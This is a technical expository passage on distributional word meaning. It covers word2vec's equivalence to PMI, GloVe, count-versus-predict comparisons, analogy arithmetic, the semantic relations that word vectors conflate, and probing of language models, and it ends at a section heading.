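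The words before the target were more useful than the words after it, and positions more than two words away added almost nothing. Because the useful relationships are close by, this weakens Pinker's worry that a child would have to search through endless possible ones. Monaghan and Christiansen's *What distributional information is useful and usable for language acquisition?* (2005) describes a later disagreement over whether children rely on the preceding word alone or on the pair of words on either side.

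A child could realistically hear as much speech as the program needs. With 100,000 words the program did barely better than chance, but with a million it did nearly as well as with the whole corpus. A mother who talked for an hour a day at the rate mothers do during free play would say about 1.5 million words a year. Conversation between adults worked just as well as the CHILDES recordings, so the method doesn't depend on the simplified way people talk to small children.

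Unlike Harris's method, which ignored frequency, this one depends on it. When Redington and colleagues replaced every count above zero with 1, the groups were only slightly better than random. In a large corpus with slips and false starts, a common word probably turns up at least once beside almost any other common word, so knowing only that two words have co-occurred is of little use. Harris could check doubtful cases with speakers, but a program that has only the corpus needs the frequencies.

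The method gives each word a single vector, so it can't distinguish the noun "hope" from the verb. It also doesn't separate grammar from meaning as cleanly as Harris wanted. Within the large group of nouns, words for food clustered together, and colours and numbers did the same among the adjectives. In a related analysis that Contreras Kallens and Christiansen reproduce, "playdough" appears among the foods. They suggest this is because small children often eat it.

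## Word2vec and its equivalence to counting, from 2013

In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues at Google released word2vec, a program that produces word vectors without first making a table of counts. It gives every word a vector of arbitrary numbers, then reads through a corpus and adjusts the numbers so that each vector gets better at predicting the words nearby. Papers on the method usually call these vectors "embeddings". Word2vec quickly became popular, partly because of its speed. *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues, 2013) reported that a single machine could train on more than 100 billion words in a day.

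Within about a year of word2vec's release, two researchers showed that its best-known version is trained to approximate pointwise mutual information (PMI) minus a constant. Bullinaria and Levy had already computed PMI from counts, so predicting and counting were more closely related than they had looked.

### Skip-gram with negative sampling

Word2vec offers two models. The continuous bag-of-words model (CBOW) predicts a word from its neighbours, and skip-gram predicts the neighbours from the word. In its basic form, skip-gram must compare the correct neighbour with every other word in the vocabulary, which can take millions of calculations for one prediction. Negative sampling replaces this with the easier task of estimating whether a pair of words came from the corpus or the second word was picked at random.

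Word2vec gives every word two vectors, a word vector for when it is the target and a context vector for when it is a neighbour. Goldberg and Levy (2014) suggest a reason in *word2vec Explained*. The word "dog" seldom occurs near another "dog", so the pair should get a low score. If one vector served both roles, the score would be the dot product of that vector with itself, which can never be negative.

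The score for a pair is the product w·c, the top line of the cosine formula. The logistic function σ turns the score into a probability that the pair is real:

σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a large positive score gives nearly 1, and a large negative score gives nearly 0. For each observed pair, the program also draws k random context words, and training tries to make this sum as large as possible:

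log σ(w·c) + log σ(−w·c₁) + … + log σ(−w·cₖ)

The first term grows as the score of the observed pair rises, and the others grow as the scores of the random pairs fall. Without the random pairs, training could succeed by giving all words the same vector, with a score of about 40 for every pair, and the vectors would not distinguish one word from another. Mikolov and colleagues found that 5 to 20 random words per observed pair worked well for small corpora, and that 2 to 5 could be enough for large ones.

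Rong (2014), in *word2vec Parameter Learning Explained*, derives the adjustment that follows each pair. For the context vector it is:

new c = old c + η × (t − σ(w·c)) × w

Here t is 1 for an observed pair and 0 for a random one, and η is a small step size. Suppose "kettle" has the word vector (1, 0), "boil" has the context vector (0, 1), and η is 0.1. Their score is 0, so the program gives the pair a probability of 0.5. If the pair occurs in the corpus, the error is 0.5, and the program adds 0.05 times the vector for "kettle" to the vector for "boil", which becomes (0.05, 1). It adjusts "kettle" in the same way, to (1, 0.05). The score rises from 0 to 0.10. For a random pair the error is negative, so the vectors move apart. Rong compares the process to strings that drag each vector back and forth until the positions settle.

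"Tea" and "coffee" should end up with similar vectors because training moves both toward the context vectors for "drink" and "cup". Goldberg and Levy thought this argument was too loose. They wrote "Good question. We don't really know" about why the method produces good word vectors.

### Deriving PMI from the objective

The same two researchers soon found part of the answer. Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* (2014), worked out which score would be best for each pair if training could set every score separately. (This is Omer Levy, not the Joseph Levy who worked with Bullinaria.)

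The earlier invented corpus of 10,000 word-context pairs illustrates the derivation. "Kettle" and "boil" co-occurred 20 times, compared with 2 expected by chance. With k = 5, the program draws 500 random contexts for the 100 occurrences of "kettle". "Boil" makes up 2 per cent of all contexts, so about 10 of those draws should be "boil". Training therefore presents "kettle" with "boil" about 30 times, 20 times as a real pair and 10 times as a random one. The best estimate of the probability that the pair is real is 20/30, or two thirds. The score that gives this probability is the natural logarithm of 2.

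In general, let N be the number of times a pair occurs and E the number that chance predicts. All the terms in the objective that involve this pair add up to:

N log σ(x) + kE log σ(−x)

where x is the pair's score. At the maximum the slope is zero:

N σ(−x) − kE σ(x) = 0

Since σ(x) / σ(−x) equals e^x, this gives e^x = N / (kE), and so:

x = log(N / E) − log k = PMI − log k

For "kettle" and "boil", the ratio N/E is 10, and log 10 − log 5 is log 2, as before. "The" also occurred 20 times with "kettle", but 20 is also the number expected by chance, so N/E is 1 and the best score is −log 5. Word2vec therefore corrects for common words in much the same way as PMI does, although nobody programmed it to compute PMI.

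The result concerns the product of a word vector and a context vector, which measures a syntagmatic relation, such as the one between "kettle" and "boil". To find paradigmatic relations, researchers usually throw the context vectors away and compare word vectors with each other. Levy and Goldberg knew of no formal proof that training makes the vectors of similar words similar, but the equation makes it plausible. If two words have the same PMI with every context, their vectors need the same product with every context vector, so separating the two vectors would not improve the objective.

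### What changes with few dimensions

The derivation assumes that each score can take its best value independently of the others. *InfiniteWalk* (2020) notes that this requires at least as many dimensions as there are words in the vocabulary, though a later analysis relaxed the conditions. Levy and Goldberg's experiments used 189,533 words and at most 1,000 dimensions. Two sets of vectors that size hold about 380 million numbers, but the words form about 36 billion possible pairs, so most scores have to be compromises.

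When approximating the table, singular value decomposition (SVD) gives an error of a given size the same weight in every cell, while word2vec gives it more weight if the pair occurs often, either in the corpus or among the random draws. *Correspondence Analysis and PMI-Based Word Embeddings* (2024) describes word2vec's objective as roughly a sum of squared errors in which frequent pairs have more weight.

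This reduces PMI's tendency to overrate rare pairs. In the earlier example, "samovar" and a misspelling occurred together once, which gave them a PMI of log 10,000, or 9.2. With k = 5, the best score would be 7.6. But a score of 3 gives a probability of 0.95, and because the pair occurs only once, a higher score would barely improve the training objective. For pairs that never occur together, the best score is minus infinity, but a moderately negative score does nearly as well.

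Levy and Goldberg trained skip-gram on 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia and compared it with two count-based methods. One used shifted positive PMI, which subtracts log k from the PMI and replaces negative results with zero. The other applied SVD to the matrix of those values. They tried k = 1, 5 and 15 for each method. The table shows each method's best result, as a correlation with human ratings for the first two tests and as the share of correct answers for the others.

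| Test | Shifted positive PMI | With SVD | Skip-gram |
|---|---|---|---|
| WordSim-353 word pairs | 0.687 | 0.691 | 0.666 |
| MEN word pairs | 0.721 | 0.735 | 0.716 |
| Mixed analogies | 0.655 | 0.567 | 0.619 |
| Grammatical analogies | 0.466 | 0.448 | 0.627 |

The methods are about equal on ratings of word pairs, but skip-gram is far ahead on grammatical analogies such as "good is to best as smart is to smartest". Levy and Goldberg suspected that the weighting was responsible, because these analogies depend on very common neighbours such as "the", "many" and "will". The table of shifted positive PMI came within 0.0001 per cent of the best possible value of skip-gram's objective, while skip-gram with 1,000 dimensions missed it by 6 to 7 per cent. So a method can fit the objective almost perfectly and still do worse on a test. The equivalence is between the targets of the two methods, not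 the vectors they produce.

### GloVe

Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, fitted vectors to a table of counts directly. They began with ratios of probabilities, which they illustrated with "ice" and "steam" in a corpus of 6 billion words:

| Context word | Probability near "ice" | Probability near "steam" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| solid | 0.00019 | 0.000022 | 8.9 |
| gas | 0.000066 | 0.00078 | 0.085 |
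| water | 0.0030 | 0.0022 | 1.36 |
| fashion | 0.000017 | 0.000018 | 0.96 |

"Water" is common near both words and "fashion" is rare near both, so neither helps to distinguish ice from steam, and both ratios are close to 1. "Solid" and "gas" have ratios far from 1. Pennington and colleagues wanted the difference between two word vectors to express these ratios. That requirement, along with the condition that words and contexts can swap roles, led them to this equation:

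w·c + b(w) + b(c) = log N

N is again the number of times the word and the context occur together. The two b terms are single numbers learned in training, one for each word and one for each context. If they equalled the logarithms of the word's and the context's total counts, the product w·c would be PMI minus another constant, the logarithm of the total number of pairs. For "kettle" and "boil", log 20 − log 100 − log 200 equals log 10 − log 10,000. Training doesn't force the b terms to take those values, but *Why So Down?* (2019) cites a finding that they correlate strongly with the logarithms of word counts. GloVe therefore fits a quantity closely related to PMI.

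GloVe also gives frequent pairs more weight, up to 100 co-occurrences. It leaves out pairs that never occur together, whereas skip-gram gets some evidence about them from its random draws.

### Counting against predicting

Before the mathematical connection was widely known, Baroni, Dinu and Kruszewski (2014) compared counting and prediction in *Don't count, predict!*, using a corpus of 2.8 billion words. They built 36 sets of count vectors, varying the window, weighting and number of dimensions, and trained 48 sets with word2vec's CBOW model. They had worked with counts for years and were annoyed by the enthusiasm for prediction, so they hoped to find that it was unjustified.

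The "best" columns below give the highest score that any setting achieved on each test. The "worst" columns give the scores of the single model of each kind that ranked lowest across all the tests.

| Test | Counts, best | Prediction, best | Counts, worst | Prediction, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubenstein and Goodenough's noun pairs | 74 | 84 | 11 | 74 |
| TOEFL synonyms | 76 | 91 | 49 | 71 |
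| Sorting 402 nouns into 21 categories | 66 | 75 | 24 | 65 |
| Typical subjects and objects of verbs | 41 | 41 | −6 | 33 |
| Analogies | 49 | 68 | 1 | 27 |

Prediction models scored higher than count models on most of the tests, often by a wide margin, and poor settings lowered their scores much less. But the worst count model used neither PMI nor SVD, so its scores don't show what a researcher who followed Bullinaria and Levy's advice would get. Training on prediction also didn't guarantee good results. An older set of vectors, trained for two months to predict words in Wikipedia, scored only 56 on the TOEFL questions. Baroni and colleagues acknowledged that they would have reached the opposite conclusion if they had used those vectors to represent prediction.

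Levy, Goldberg and Dagan, in *Improving Distributional Similarity with Lessons Learned from Word Embeddings* (2015), looked for the source of word2vec's advantage in details that users seldom noticed. Some of these were in the program's code but not in the papers about it. They applied the same details to counting wherever they could:

- Word2vec varies the size of the window at random, which gives nearer neighbours more weight. With a maximum of five words on each side, a word five places away counts one fifth as much as an adjacent one.
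- It deletes many occurrences of common words before training. At the usual setting, a word that makes up 5 per cent of the corpus loses almost 99 per cent of its occurrences. The deletions also bring more distant words into the window.
- It draws random contexts in proportion to their counts raised to the power of 3/4. A context that occurs 10,000 times is then 1,000 times as likely a pick as one that occurs once, instead of 10,000 times.

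Using the same 3/4 power when calculating PMI raises the number of co-occurrences that chance predicts for rare contexts, which lowers their inflated PMI. This change alone improved results by more than three points per task on average. When Levy and colleagues tuned similar settings for positive PMI, SVD, skip-gram and GloVe, they found no consistent advantage for any of the four. Changing one setting often helped more than switching to a better algorithm or a larger corpus.

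Their study is better evidence about the cause of the gap, since Baroni and colleagues used these details with word2vec but not with the count models. It also fits the derivation, which gives little reason to expect a large difference between methods that use the same information. Baroni and colleagues' practical advice could still be sound, because someone who ran word2vec with its default settings in 2014 got good vectors without knowing which details mattered.

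Pennington and colleagues represented each word by the sum of its two vectors, which improved GloVe's results slightly. Levy and colleagues point out that the cosine of two such sums mixes paradigmatic and syntagmatic relations, so "tea" can score high with both "coffee" and "drink".

### King minus man plus woman

Word2vec's most famous result is that arithmetic with its vectors can complete analogies. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector near "queen". Mikolov and colleagues reported that "Madrid" minus "Spain" plus "France" is closer to "Paris" than to any other word. If man is related to woman as king is to queen, the four vectors should form a parallelogram.

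The standard test has 19,544 questions. Some are about facts, such as "Athens is to Greece as Berlin is to what?", and others are about grammar, such as "dance is to dancing as fly is to what?". A program does the arithmetic, finds the word whose vector has the highest cosine with the result, and gets a point only if that is the expected word. Skip-gram trained on a billion words of news scored about 61 per cent. GloVe scored 75 per cent with 42 billion words of web text.

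These figures are hard to interpret because Mikolov and colleagues, Baroni and colleagues, and Levy and Goldberg all excluded the three words in the question from the possible answers. Tal Linzen argued in 2016 that this can inflate the scores, because a program may get the right answer merely by finding a close neighbour of one of those words.

Some invented vectors show how this can happen. Let "king" be (9, 3), "queen" (9, −1), "man" (2, 1) and "woman" (2, 0). The step from "man" to "woman" is (0, −1), but the step from "king" to "queen" is four times as long, so the vectors don't form a parallelogram. Subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives (9, 2). Its cosine is 0.995 with "king", 0.976 with "woman", 0.970 with "man" and only 0.946 with "queen". The program still answers "queen" because the rule removes the three closer words.

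In this case it would also answer "queen" if it ignored "man" and "woman" and returned the nearest neighbour of "king". Linzen proposed running simple baselines like this alongside the test. A high score is evidence of a consistent relation only to the extent that it exceeds the baselines' scores.

The corpus and vocabulary size affect the scores too. Pennington and colleagues found that GloVe scored higher on the factual questions after training on Wikipedia than after training on a larger collection of news. They attributed this to the many questions about cities and countries, since most of these places have thorough Wikipedia articles. Baroni and colleagues note that the task is easier with fewer words to search. They used 300,000, while earlier studies had used 700,000 or a million.

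### Why the arithmetic works at all

Even if the scores are inflated, the vectors often move in roughly the right direction, and the link to PMI suggests why. Mikolov and colleagues gave an early explanation for addition. The model's scores are related to the logarithms of probabilities, and adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying probabilities. The sum of "Russian" and "river" therefore favours contexts that are likely with both words, and "Volga River" occurs in such contexts.

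Subtraction works the same way with ratios. The table below gives invented figures for how many times more often than chance each word occurs near "throne" and "beard":

| | throne | beard |
|---|---|---|
| man | 0.5 | 4 |
| woman | 0.5 | 1 |
| king | 10 | 8 |
| queen | 10 | 2 |

"King" occurs near "throne" at 20 times the rate for "man", and near "beard" at twice the rate. The same ratios hold between "queen" and "woman". PMI is logarithmic, so equal ratios become equal differences between the rows, and king − man = queen − woman. If this held for every context, and the vectors reproduced PMI exactly, the parallelogram would also be exact.

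*InfiniteWalk* describes two lines of work on why the ratios match. Some researchers built models of how text arises and showed that these models lead to linear relations between words. Others, including Allen and colleagues, derived such relations from the geometry of the PMI table, without the strong assumptions those models need.

Korchinski and colleagues (2025), in *On the emergence of linear analogies in word embeddings*, explain the parallelograms by the attributes of words. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) summarises their argument that parallelograms must appear if words have discrete attributes, such as gender, and these attributes control which words co-occur. In the invented table, being royal multiplies the figure for "throne" by 20, whatever the person's gender. Taking logarithms turns multiplication into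 addition, so each attribute adds a fixed amount. The ratios for real words will match only roughly, because "queen" also occurs with bees and "king" with beds.

This explains parallelograms in a full table of PMI values, whereas word2vec usually has a few hundred dimensions. Karkada and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-form training dynamics reveal learned features and linear structure in word2vec-like models*, replaced word2vec's objective with a close approximation that they could solve exactly. The solution keeps the strongest patterns in a table of co-occurrences, much as SVD does, and training acquires them one after another. Nava and Wyart use a table of this kind, in which the value for a pair that occurs r times as often as chance is:

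2(r − 1) / (r + 1)

When r is close to 1, this is almost the same as PMI, but it avoids the extreme values that cause trouble for PMI. At r = 10 it is 1.64, compared with a PMI of 2.30, and for pairs that never co-occur it is −2 instead of minus infinity.

Relations that vary by degree produce other shapes. According to Nava and Wyart, recent work predicts that the months lie on a circle, because their co-occurrences follow the seasons, and that cities form a rough map. Nava and Wyart extend the approach to categories within categories. They found that words close together in WordNet, a database that arranges nouns from general to specific, tend to co-occur more often. From this they predicted that the strongest patterns would separate broad groups first, such as plants from animals, and then narrower ones, such as birds from fish. Vectors for many sampled groups of words matched the prediction.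 They calculated these vectors directly from the table of co-occurrences, without training a program to predict anything.

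## Meaning relations that word vectors confuse

Cosine similarity gives one number for each pair of words, but words can be related in several ways. "Hot" and "warm" have similar meanings, "hot" and "cold" have opposite meanings, "coffee" and "cup" name things that people use together, and "dog" names a kind of animal. All of these pairs often have high scores. Sometimes the corpus contains enough information to tell the relations apart, but cosine similarity doesn't capture it. In other cases, what people write barely reflects the difference.

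### Hot and cold

Most things that can be hot can also be cold, so writers use the two words in the same kinds of sentences. *A Hybrid Protocol for Large-Scale Semantic Dataset Generation in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) gives the example of "the water is hot" and "the water is cold". These invented counts show the effect on a cosine:

| | water | weather | coat | fan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hot | 9 | 7 | 1 | 4 |
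| cold | 8 | 8 | 4 | 1 |

The cosine is 0.93. The last two columns clearly separate "hot" from "cold", because people put on coats when it is cold and turn on fans when it is hot, but the large counts for "water" and "weather" outweigh this difference. Human readers do use such clues, as in Charles and Miller's sorting experiment.

In *Statistical discrimination of the synonymy/antonymy relationship between words* (1967), Lewis, Baxendale and Bennett looked for a statistical way to tell synonyms from antonyms. One clue is that opposites often occur together, especially in certain patterns. In 2003 Dekang Lin and colleagues used two such patterns, "from X to Y" and "either X or Y". People write "from hot to cold", but seldom "either a doctor or a physician". A program can take pairs with similar vectors and reject those that often occur in these patterns. This removes opposites from a list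 of synonyms but doesn't identify them as opposites, because "from Monday to Friday" and "either tea or coffee" fit the patterns too.

In 2016 Nikola Mrkšić and colleagues introduced counter-fitting, which adjusts trained vectors by pushing antonyms apart and drawing synonyms together. The method needs existing lists of antonym and synonym pairs, so an improved score after counter-fitting is not evidence that the corpus contained the distinction.

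### Coffee and cup

For years researchers tested vectors on ratings that mixed similarity with relatedness, most famously those in WordSim-353, a set of 353 word pairs. Gabrilovich (2002), in *The WordSimilarity-353 Test Collection*, describes the ratings as similarity scores but also reports that raters estimated relatedness, from 0 for "totally unrelated" to 10. The instructions asked for a similarity score and told raters to count antonyms as similar. Coffee and cup received 6.8, more than car and train, so vectors that separated drinks from crockery would score lower. The correlations of nearly 0.7 that Levy and Goldberg reported on this set are therefore weak evidence that vectors capture similarity.

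Some word pairs get very different scores depending on whether raters are asked about similarity or relatedness. Szumlanski, Gomez and Sims (2013) asked new raters how related Miller and Charles's 30 noun pairs were, using the same scale from 0 to 4, in *A New Set of Norms for Semantic Relatedness Measures*. "Car" and "automobile" scored 3.92 for similarity and 4.00 for relatedness, while "journey" and "car" scored 1.16 for similarity and 3.00 for relatedness.

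Hill, Reichart and Korhonen (2014) designed *SimLex-999* to measure similarity alone. They took 900 pairs from a study in which people saw a word and wrote down the first related word they thought of, so these pairs were all associated to some degree. They added 99 unassociated pairs. The instructions gave cup and mug as an example of synonyms, and car and tyre as an example of related words that are not very similar. About 50 people rated each pair. The table compares some of their ratings with association strength, both on a scale from 0 to 10. Most association scores are near the bottom of the scale, so 2 is fairly high.

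| Pair | Association | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| student, pupil | 6.80 | 9.40 |
| attention, awareness | 0.10 | 8.73 |
| leave, enter | 2.16 | 1.38 |
| smart, dumb | 2.10 | 0.60 |

To check that the instructions had worked, Hill and colleagues had 100 more people use them to rate the WordSim-353 pairs. The average rating fell from 5.91 to 4.07. Old and new ratings correlated at 0.73 on a subset containing similar pairs, but at only 0.38 on one containing pairs related in other ways.

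Vectors did much worse on the new test, SimLex-999. Their correlations with its human ratings ranged from 0.098 to 0.414, while two raters agreed with each other at 0.67 on average. One model had scored 0.71 on WordSim-353 according to its developers, above the 0.61 agreement between raters on that test. On SimLex-999, it came last of the three prediction models that Hill and colleagues compared. A perfect method could score above these agreement figures, because researchers compare a method with the average of many raters, which is steadier than any one rater's scores. On WordSim-353, a single rater correlated with that average at 0.76.

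Association was at least part of the cause, since every model did worse on the 333 most strongly associated pairs than on the whole set. Vectors built from grammatical partners, the kind of context Harper had used, did better than vectors built from all neighbouring words. Narrowing the window helped less than Sahlgren's lists for "knife" might suggest. Word2vec scored almost the same with windows of 2 and 10 words, and LSA did slightly better with the wider one. Narrow windows did help with verbs and adjectives.

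Word vectors can also score low on SimLex-999 because it defines similarity strictly. In *Disentangling Similarity and Relatedness in Topic Models*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that, on a scale from 0 to 1, breakfast and dinner score 0.149 in SimLex-999 but 0.941 in a set where raters judged whether two things belong to the same category. Vectors that put breakfast near dinner would therefore match the second set but not SimLex-999.

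### Dogs and animals

Linguists call "animal" a hypernym of "dog", and "dog" a hyponym of "animal". Cosine similarity is symmetric, so it gives the pair the same score in either order and can't show which word is more general.

In 2005 Weeds and Weir, in *Co-occurrence Retrieval*, suggested measuring the two directions separately. "Animal" can generally replace "dog", but "dog" often can't replace "animal". Suppose "dog" occurs in 40 different contexts, "animal" occurs in 100, and they share 30:

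share of the contexts of "dog" that "animal" covers = 30 / 40 = 0.75

share of the contexts of "animal" that "dog" covers = 30 / 100 = 0.30

The difference suggests that "animal" is the more general word. Also in 2005, Maayan Geffet and Ido Dagan turned this idea into the distributional inclusion hypothesis, which holds that the characteristic contexts of a specific word should also occur with its hypernym.

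Weeds and Weir tested how well each way of combining the two shares reproduced WordNet's nearest neighbours for 2,000 nouns. Chance would give an overlap score of 0.08. For the rarer nouns, a measure that treated both directions equally scored 0.153, and one that gave more weight to covering the original noun's contexts scored 0.290. For common nouns the gain was small, from 0.312 to 0.334. These results support using an asymmetric measure, but WordNet's neighbours include synonyms and words at the same level, so the comparison doesn't show whether the measure picks out the more general word.

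Inclusion has two obvious weaknesses. First, a common word appears in more contexts than a rare one, whatever the two words mean. "Mammal" is more general than "dog" but much less common, so a finite corpus will lack it in many of the contexts where "dog" occurs. Second, people choose the word that suits the occasion. They write "the dog barked" and "she walked the dog", but hardly ever "she walked the mammal", even though it would be true. A better formula can partly correct for frequency, but it can't recover contexts that are missing because people chose a different word.

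In 1992 Marti Hearst proposed searching the corpus for phrases like "animals such as dogs" and "dogs and other animals", which show directly which word is more general. As with opposites, the useful evidence is in sentences that contain both words, and comparing the words' separate rows leaves it out.

### One vector for several senses

Two test sentences from *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) use "block" in different senses. In one, a child plays with a wooden block, and in the other, someone has to block an annoying user online. A static word vector represents both uses as the same word and combines their contexts.

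Suppose "bank" occurs 8 times near "loan" in its financial sense and twice near "water" in its river sense, which gives it the row (8, 2). If "lender" has the row (9, 0) and "shore" has (0, 5), then "bank" has a cosine of 0.97 with "lender" and 0.24 with "shore", although "lender" and "shore" have a cosine of 0 with each other. The river sense looks weak only because this corpus contains more text about money. Weeds and Weir give the example of "worm", which should move closer to "virus" and away from "caterpillar" when the corpus is about computing.

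Hinrich Schütze's 1998 solution was to compare individual occurrences of a word. A program first computes an ordinary vector for every word. It then represents each occurrence of "bank" by the sum of the surrounding words' vectors. It groups these sums into clusters, and the centre of each cluster represents a sense. The program assigns a new occurrence to the nearest centre.

"The bank approved her mortgage" and "the bank raised its interest rates" share no informative words apart from "bank". The sums of their word vectors are still close, because "mortgage" and "interest" occur in similar contexts. Unlike Weaver's proposal for translation, Schütze's method needs no ready-made list of senses. But the researcher has to decide how many clusters to make, and a cluster may reflect a topic instead of a sense. With too many clusters, the method might separate uses of "bank" about mortgages from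 those about central banks.

Such clustering depends on different senses having different contexts, as the distributional hypothesis predicts. The original table was flawed because it had only one row per spelling.

### Does a bad score refute the hypothesis?

Sahlgren defends distributional methods against the complaint that they can't distinguish synonyms from antonyms. Critics who make this complaint assume that a method should sort word pairs into categories linguists have already defined, whereas Harris's method is meant to discover similarities of any kind. A method that places "cold" near "hot" has found a real similarity, since both describe temperature, even if it can't identify the relation as antonymy.

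This defence is a good answer to the demand for labels, but it is less convincing against SimLex-999, whose raters didn't label anything either. They rated the similarity of "smart" and "dumb" at 0.60 out of 10, so a method that gives the pair a high score contradicts their judgement of how similar the words are. The defence then has to rely on a broader notion of similarity, such as the one in the WordSim-353 instructions.

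Neither test refutes the claim that differences in meaning correlate with differences in distribution. A clear counterexample would be two words that differ in meaning but have the same distribution. "Hot" and "cold" are not a counterexample, because their counts of co-occurrence with "coat" and "fan" differ.

Words can also differ in distribution while meaning nearly the same thing. Bakowski (2026), in *The power of context*, studied 135 pairs of Hindi near-synonyms, each with one word from Sanskrit and one from Persian or Arabic. Bakowski trained word2vec on a large Hindi corpus, then trained a classifier to predict a word's origin from its vector. The classifier was right about 88 per cent of the time on words left out of its training, compared with about 50 per cent expected by chance. Bakowski suggests that the two groups carry different cultural associations. The result fits the distributional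 hypothesis well if those associations are part of meaning, but if meaning covers only what a word refers to, synonyms may get different vectors for reasons unrelated to meaning.

### The same relations in current language models

Language models compute a new vector for each occurrence of a word, so they don't have to merge the two senses of "bank". But this creates a new problem for synonyms. In 2021 Marcos Garcia compared "we're going to the airport by coach" with versions that ended in "bus" and "bicycle". BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, placed the original word closer to its synonym than to the other word in fewer than half of such cases. Static vectors did better. Garcia suggested that BERT relied too heavily on the surrounding words, which were identical in all three sentences. In *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era* (2025), replacing a word with its antonym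 changed the vectors less than expected in every model tested, perhaps because the rest of the sentence stayed the same.

Asking a model directly gives much better results. Xiao and colleagues used 659 pairs that people had rated for both similarity and relatedness. Cosines from an OpenAI embedding model, which turns text into vectors, had correlations of only 0.35 and 0.18 with these ratings. Language models prompted to give a reason before scoring each pair on both measures reached a mean correlation of 0.85, though the formula was slightly different. Mistaking related words such as coffee and cup for similar ones is therefore no longer much of a problem in models' answers, but it remains one for anyone who compares vectors by cosine.

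Other researchers train a probe, a simple classifier, to detect a relation from a model's internal vectors. Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, put pairs of words into short sentences such as "The word A relates to B". Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models*, took each word's vector from ordinary text, where the two words could come from different sentences. Both teams kept the words in their test pairs out of the probe's training data. Cao and colleagues explain that this matters because, in an earlier study of BERT, a probe for hypernyms scored above 90 per cent when one word of each pair had appeared in its training data, but below 60 per cent, close to chance, when neither had.

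Both teams tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024, and got very different results. The first column of figures gives the highest accuracy at any layer. The second gives a score that combines precision and recall, adjusted for chance.

| Relation | Diera and Scherp | Cao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 0.98 | 0.15 |
| Synonym | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| Hypernym | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Hyponym | 0.84 | 0.22 |

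The scales differ, but that doesn't explain the whole gap. The model can compare two words in the same sentence before the probe reads its vectors, whereas the probe itself has to compare words from separate sentences. Cao and colleagues also had only 137 distinct pairs of antonym senses, and their scores come from the model's last layer, whereas Diera and Scherp found the most information around the middle. The filters that Diera and Scherp describe would let through pairs like "happy" and "unhappy", in which a prefix reveals the answer, so spelling may account for part of their 98 per cent.

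The direction of the relation is still somewhat hard to identify. Diera and Scherp reversed the order of the words in each pair, which should turn a hypernym pair into a hyponym pair and vice versa. Accuracy fell from 0.88 to 0.81 on the hypernym pairs and from 0.89 to 0.65 on the hyponym pairs. The probe had evidently learned something about which word was more general, but part of its success depended on the original order.

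Synonyms were the hardest relation for Llama in both studies. Cao and colleagues treat their result as possible evidence against the distributional hypothesis, but their probe tests for one geometrical rule that fits every pair of synonyms, including pairs it was not trained on. Harris claimed only that synonyms have nearly the same environments, and two words can meet that condition without being related by the same geometrical rule as every other pair of synonyms.

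## From word vectors to the representations of language models

Harris used the term "selection" for the elements that occur in a particular position beside a given element. A language model estimates a graded form of selection. After "she drank a cup of hot", it gives every word in its vocabulary a probability, which should be high for "tea" and "coffee" and close to zero for "car". Pretraining, the first stage of training, adjusts the model so that these probabilities fit a very large corpus.

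Harris kept the rules for classes of words separate from the likelihood of particular members. A language model combines both in one list of probabilities for the next word. After "a cup of hot", "of" gets a low probability because it would be ungrammatical, and "car" gets one because a car isn't a drink, but the list doesn't distinguish these reasons.

### How a context becomes a list of probabilities

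Most of the computation goes into producing a single vector, h, for the context. The last step compares h with an output vector v for each word in the vocabulary. A word's score is the product h·v, as in word2vec. Taking exponentials makes all the scores positive, and dividing by their sum makes them add up to 1:

p(t | c) = e^(h·v(t)) / sum over all words u of e^(h·v(u))

Suppose the context "she drank a cup of hot" has the vector (2, 1), and the vocabulary has only three words:

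| Word | Output vector | Score | e^score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tea | (1, 1) | 3 | 20.09 | 0.54 |
| coffee | (1, 0.8) | 2.8 | 16.44 | 0.45 |
| car | (−1, 1) | −1 | 0.37 | 0.01 |

The basic form of skip-gram uses the same formula, except that h is the vector of one word. In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) get from skip-gram to BERT in four steps. First, they split rarer words into subwords, which keeps the vocabulary small enough to compute the denominator in full. They then replace the window with the whole sentence, minus the word to be predicted. Next, they replace the simple product with a network of many layers that takes in the whole context. Finally, they add a great deal of text and computing power.

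The definition of pointwise mutual information (PMI) shows how close the targets remain:

log p(t | c) = PMI(t, c) + log p(t)

Like word2vec, a language model estimates how strongly a word goes with a context, though its estimate also reflects the word's overall frequency. The context is now a whole passage, which may never have occurred before.

The formula also explains why words with similar distributions get similar output vectors. Dividing one word's probability by another's cancels the bottom line, which leaves:

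log p(tea | c) − log p(coffee | c) = h · (v(tea) − v(coffee))

If "tea" and "coffee" were equally probable in every context, the right-hand side would have to be zero for every h. As long as the context vectors vary in all directions, the two output vectors would then have to be identical. Any difference between them therefore makes one word more probable than the other in some contexts. In the table the difference is (0, 0.2), so a context such as "a double shot of" would favour "coffee" if the second number in its vector were negative.

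Training brings the vectors together gradually. After each prediction, the procedure changes every output vector by a rule like word2vec's, in which t is now 1 for the word that occurred and 0 for all others, p is the word's predicted probability, and η is again the step size:

new v = old v + η × (t − p) × h

As in word2vec, the output vectors of words that occur in the same contexts move in the same direction during training. This doesn't imply that the vectors a model computes for "coach" and "bus" within a sentence will be close. Garcia tested BERT and found that the vectors for such synonyms often weren't.

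### Order, composition and a vector for each occurrence

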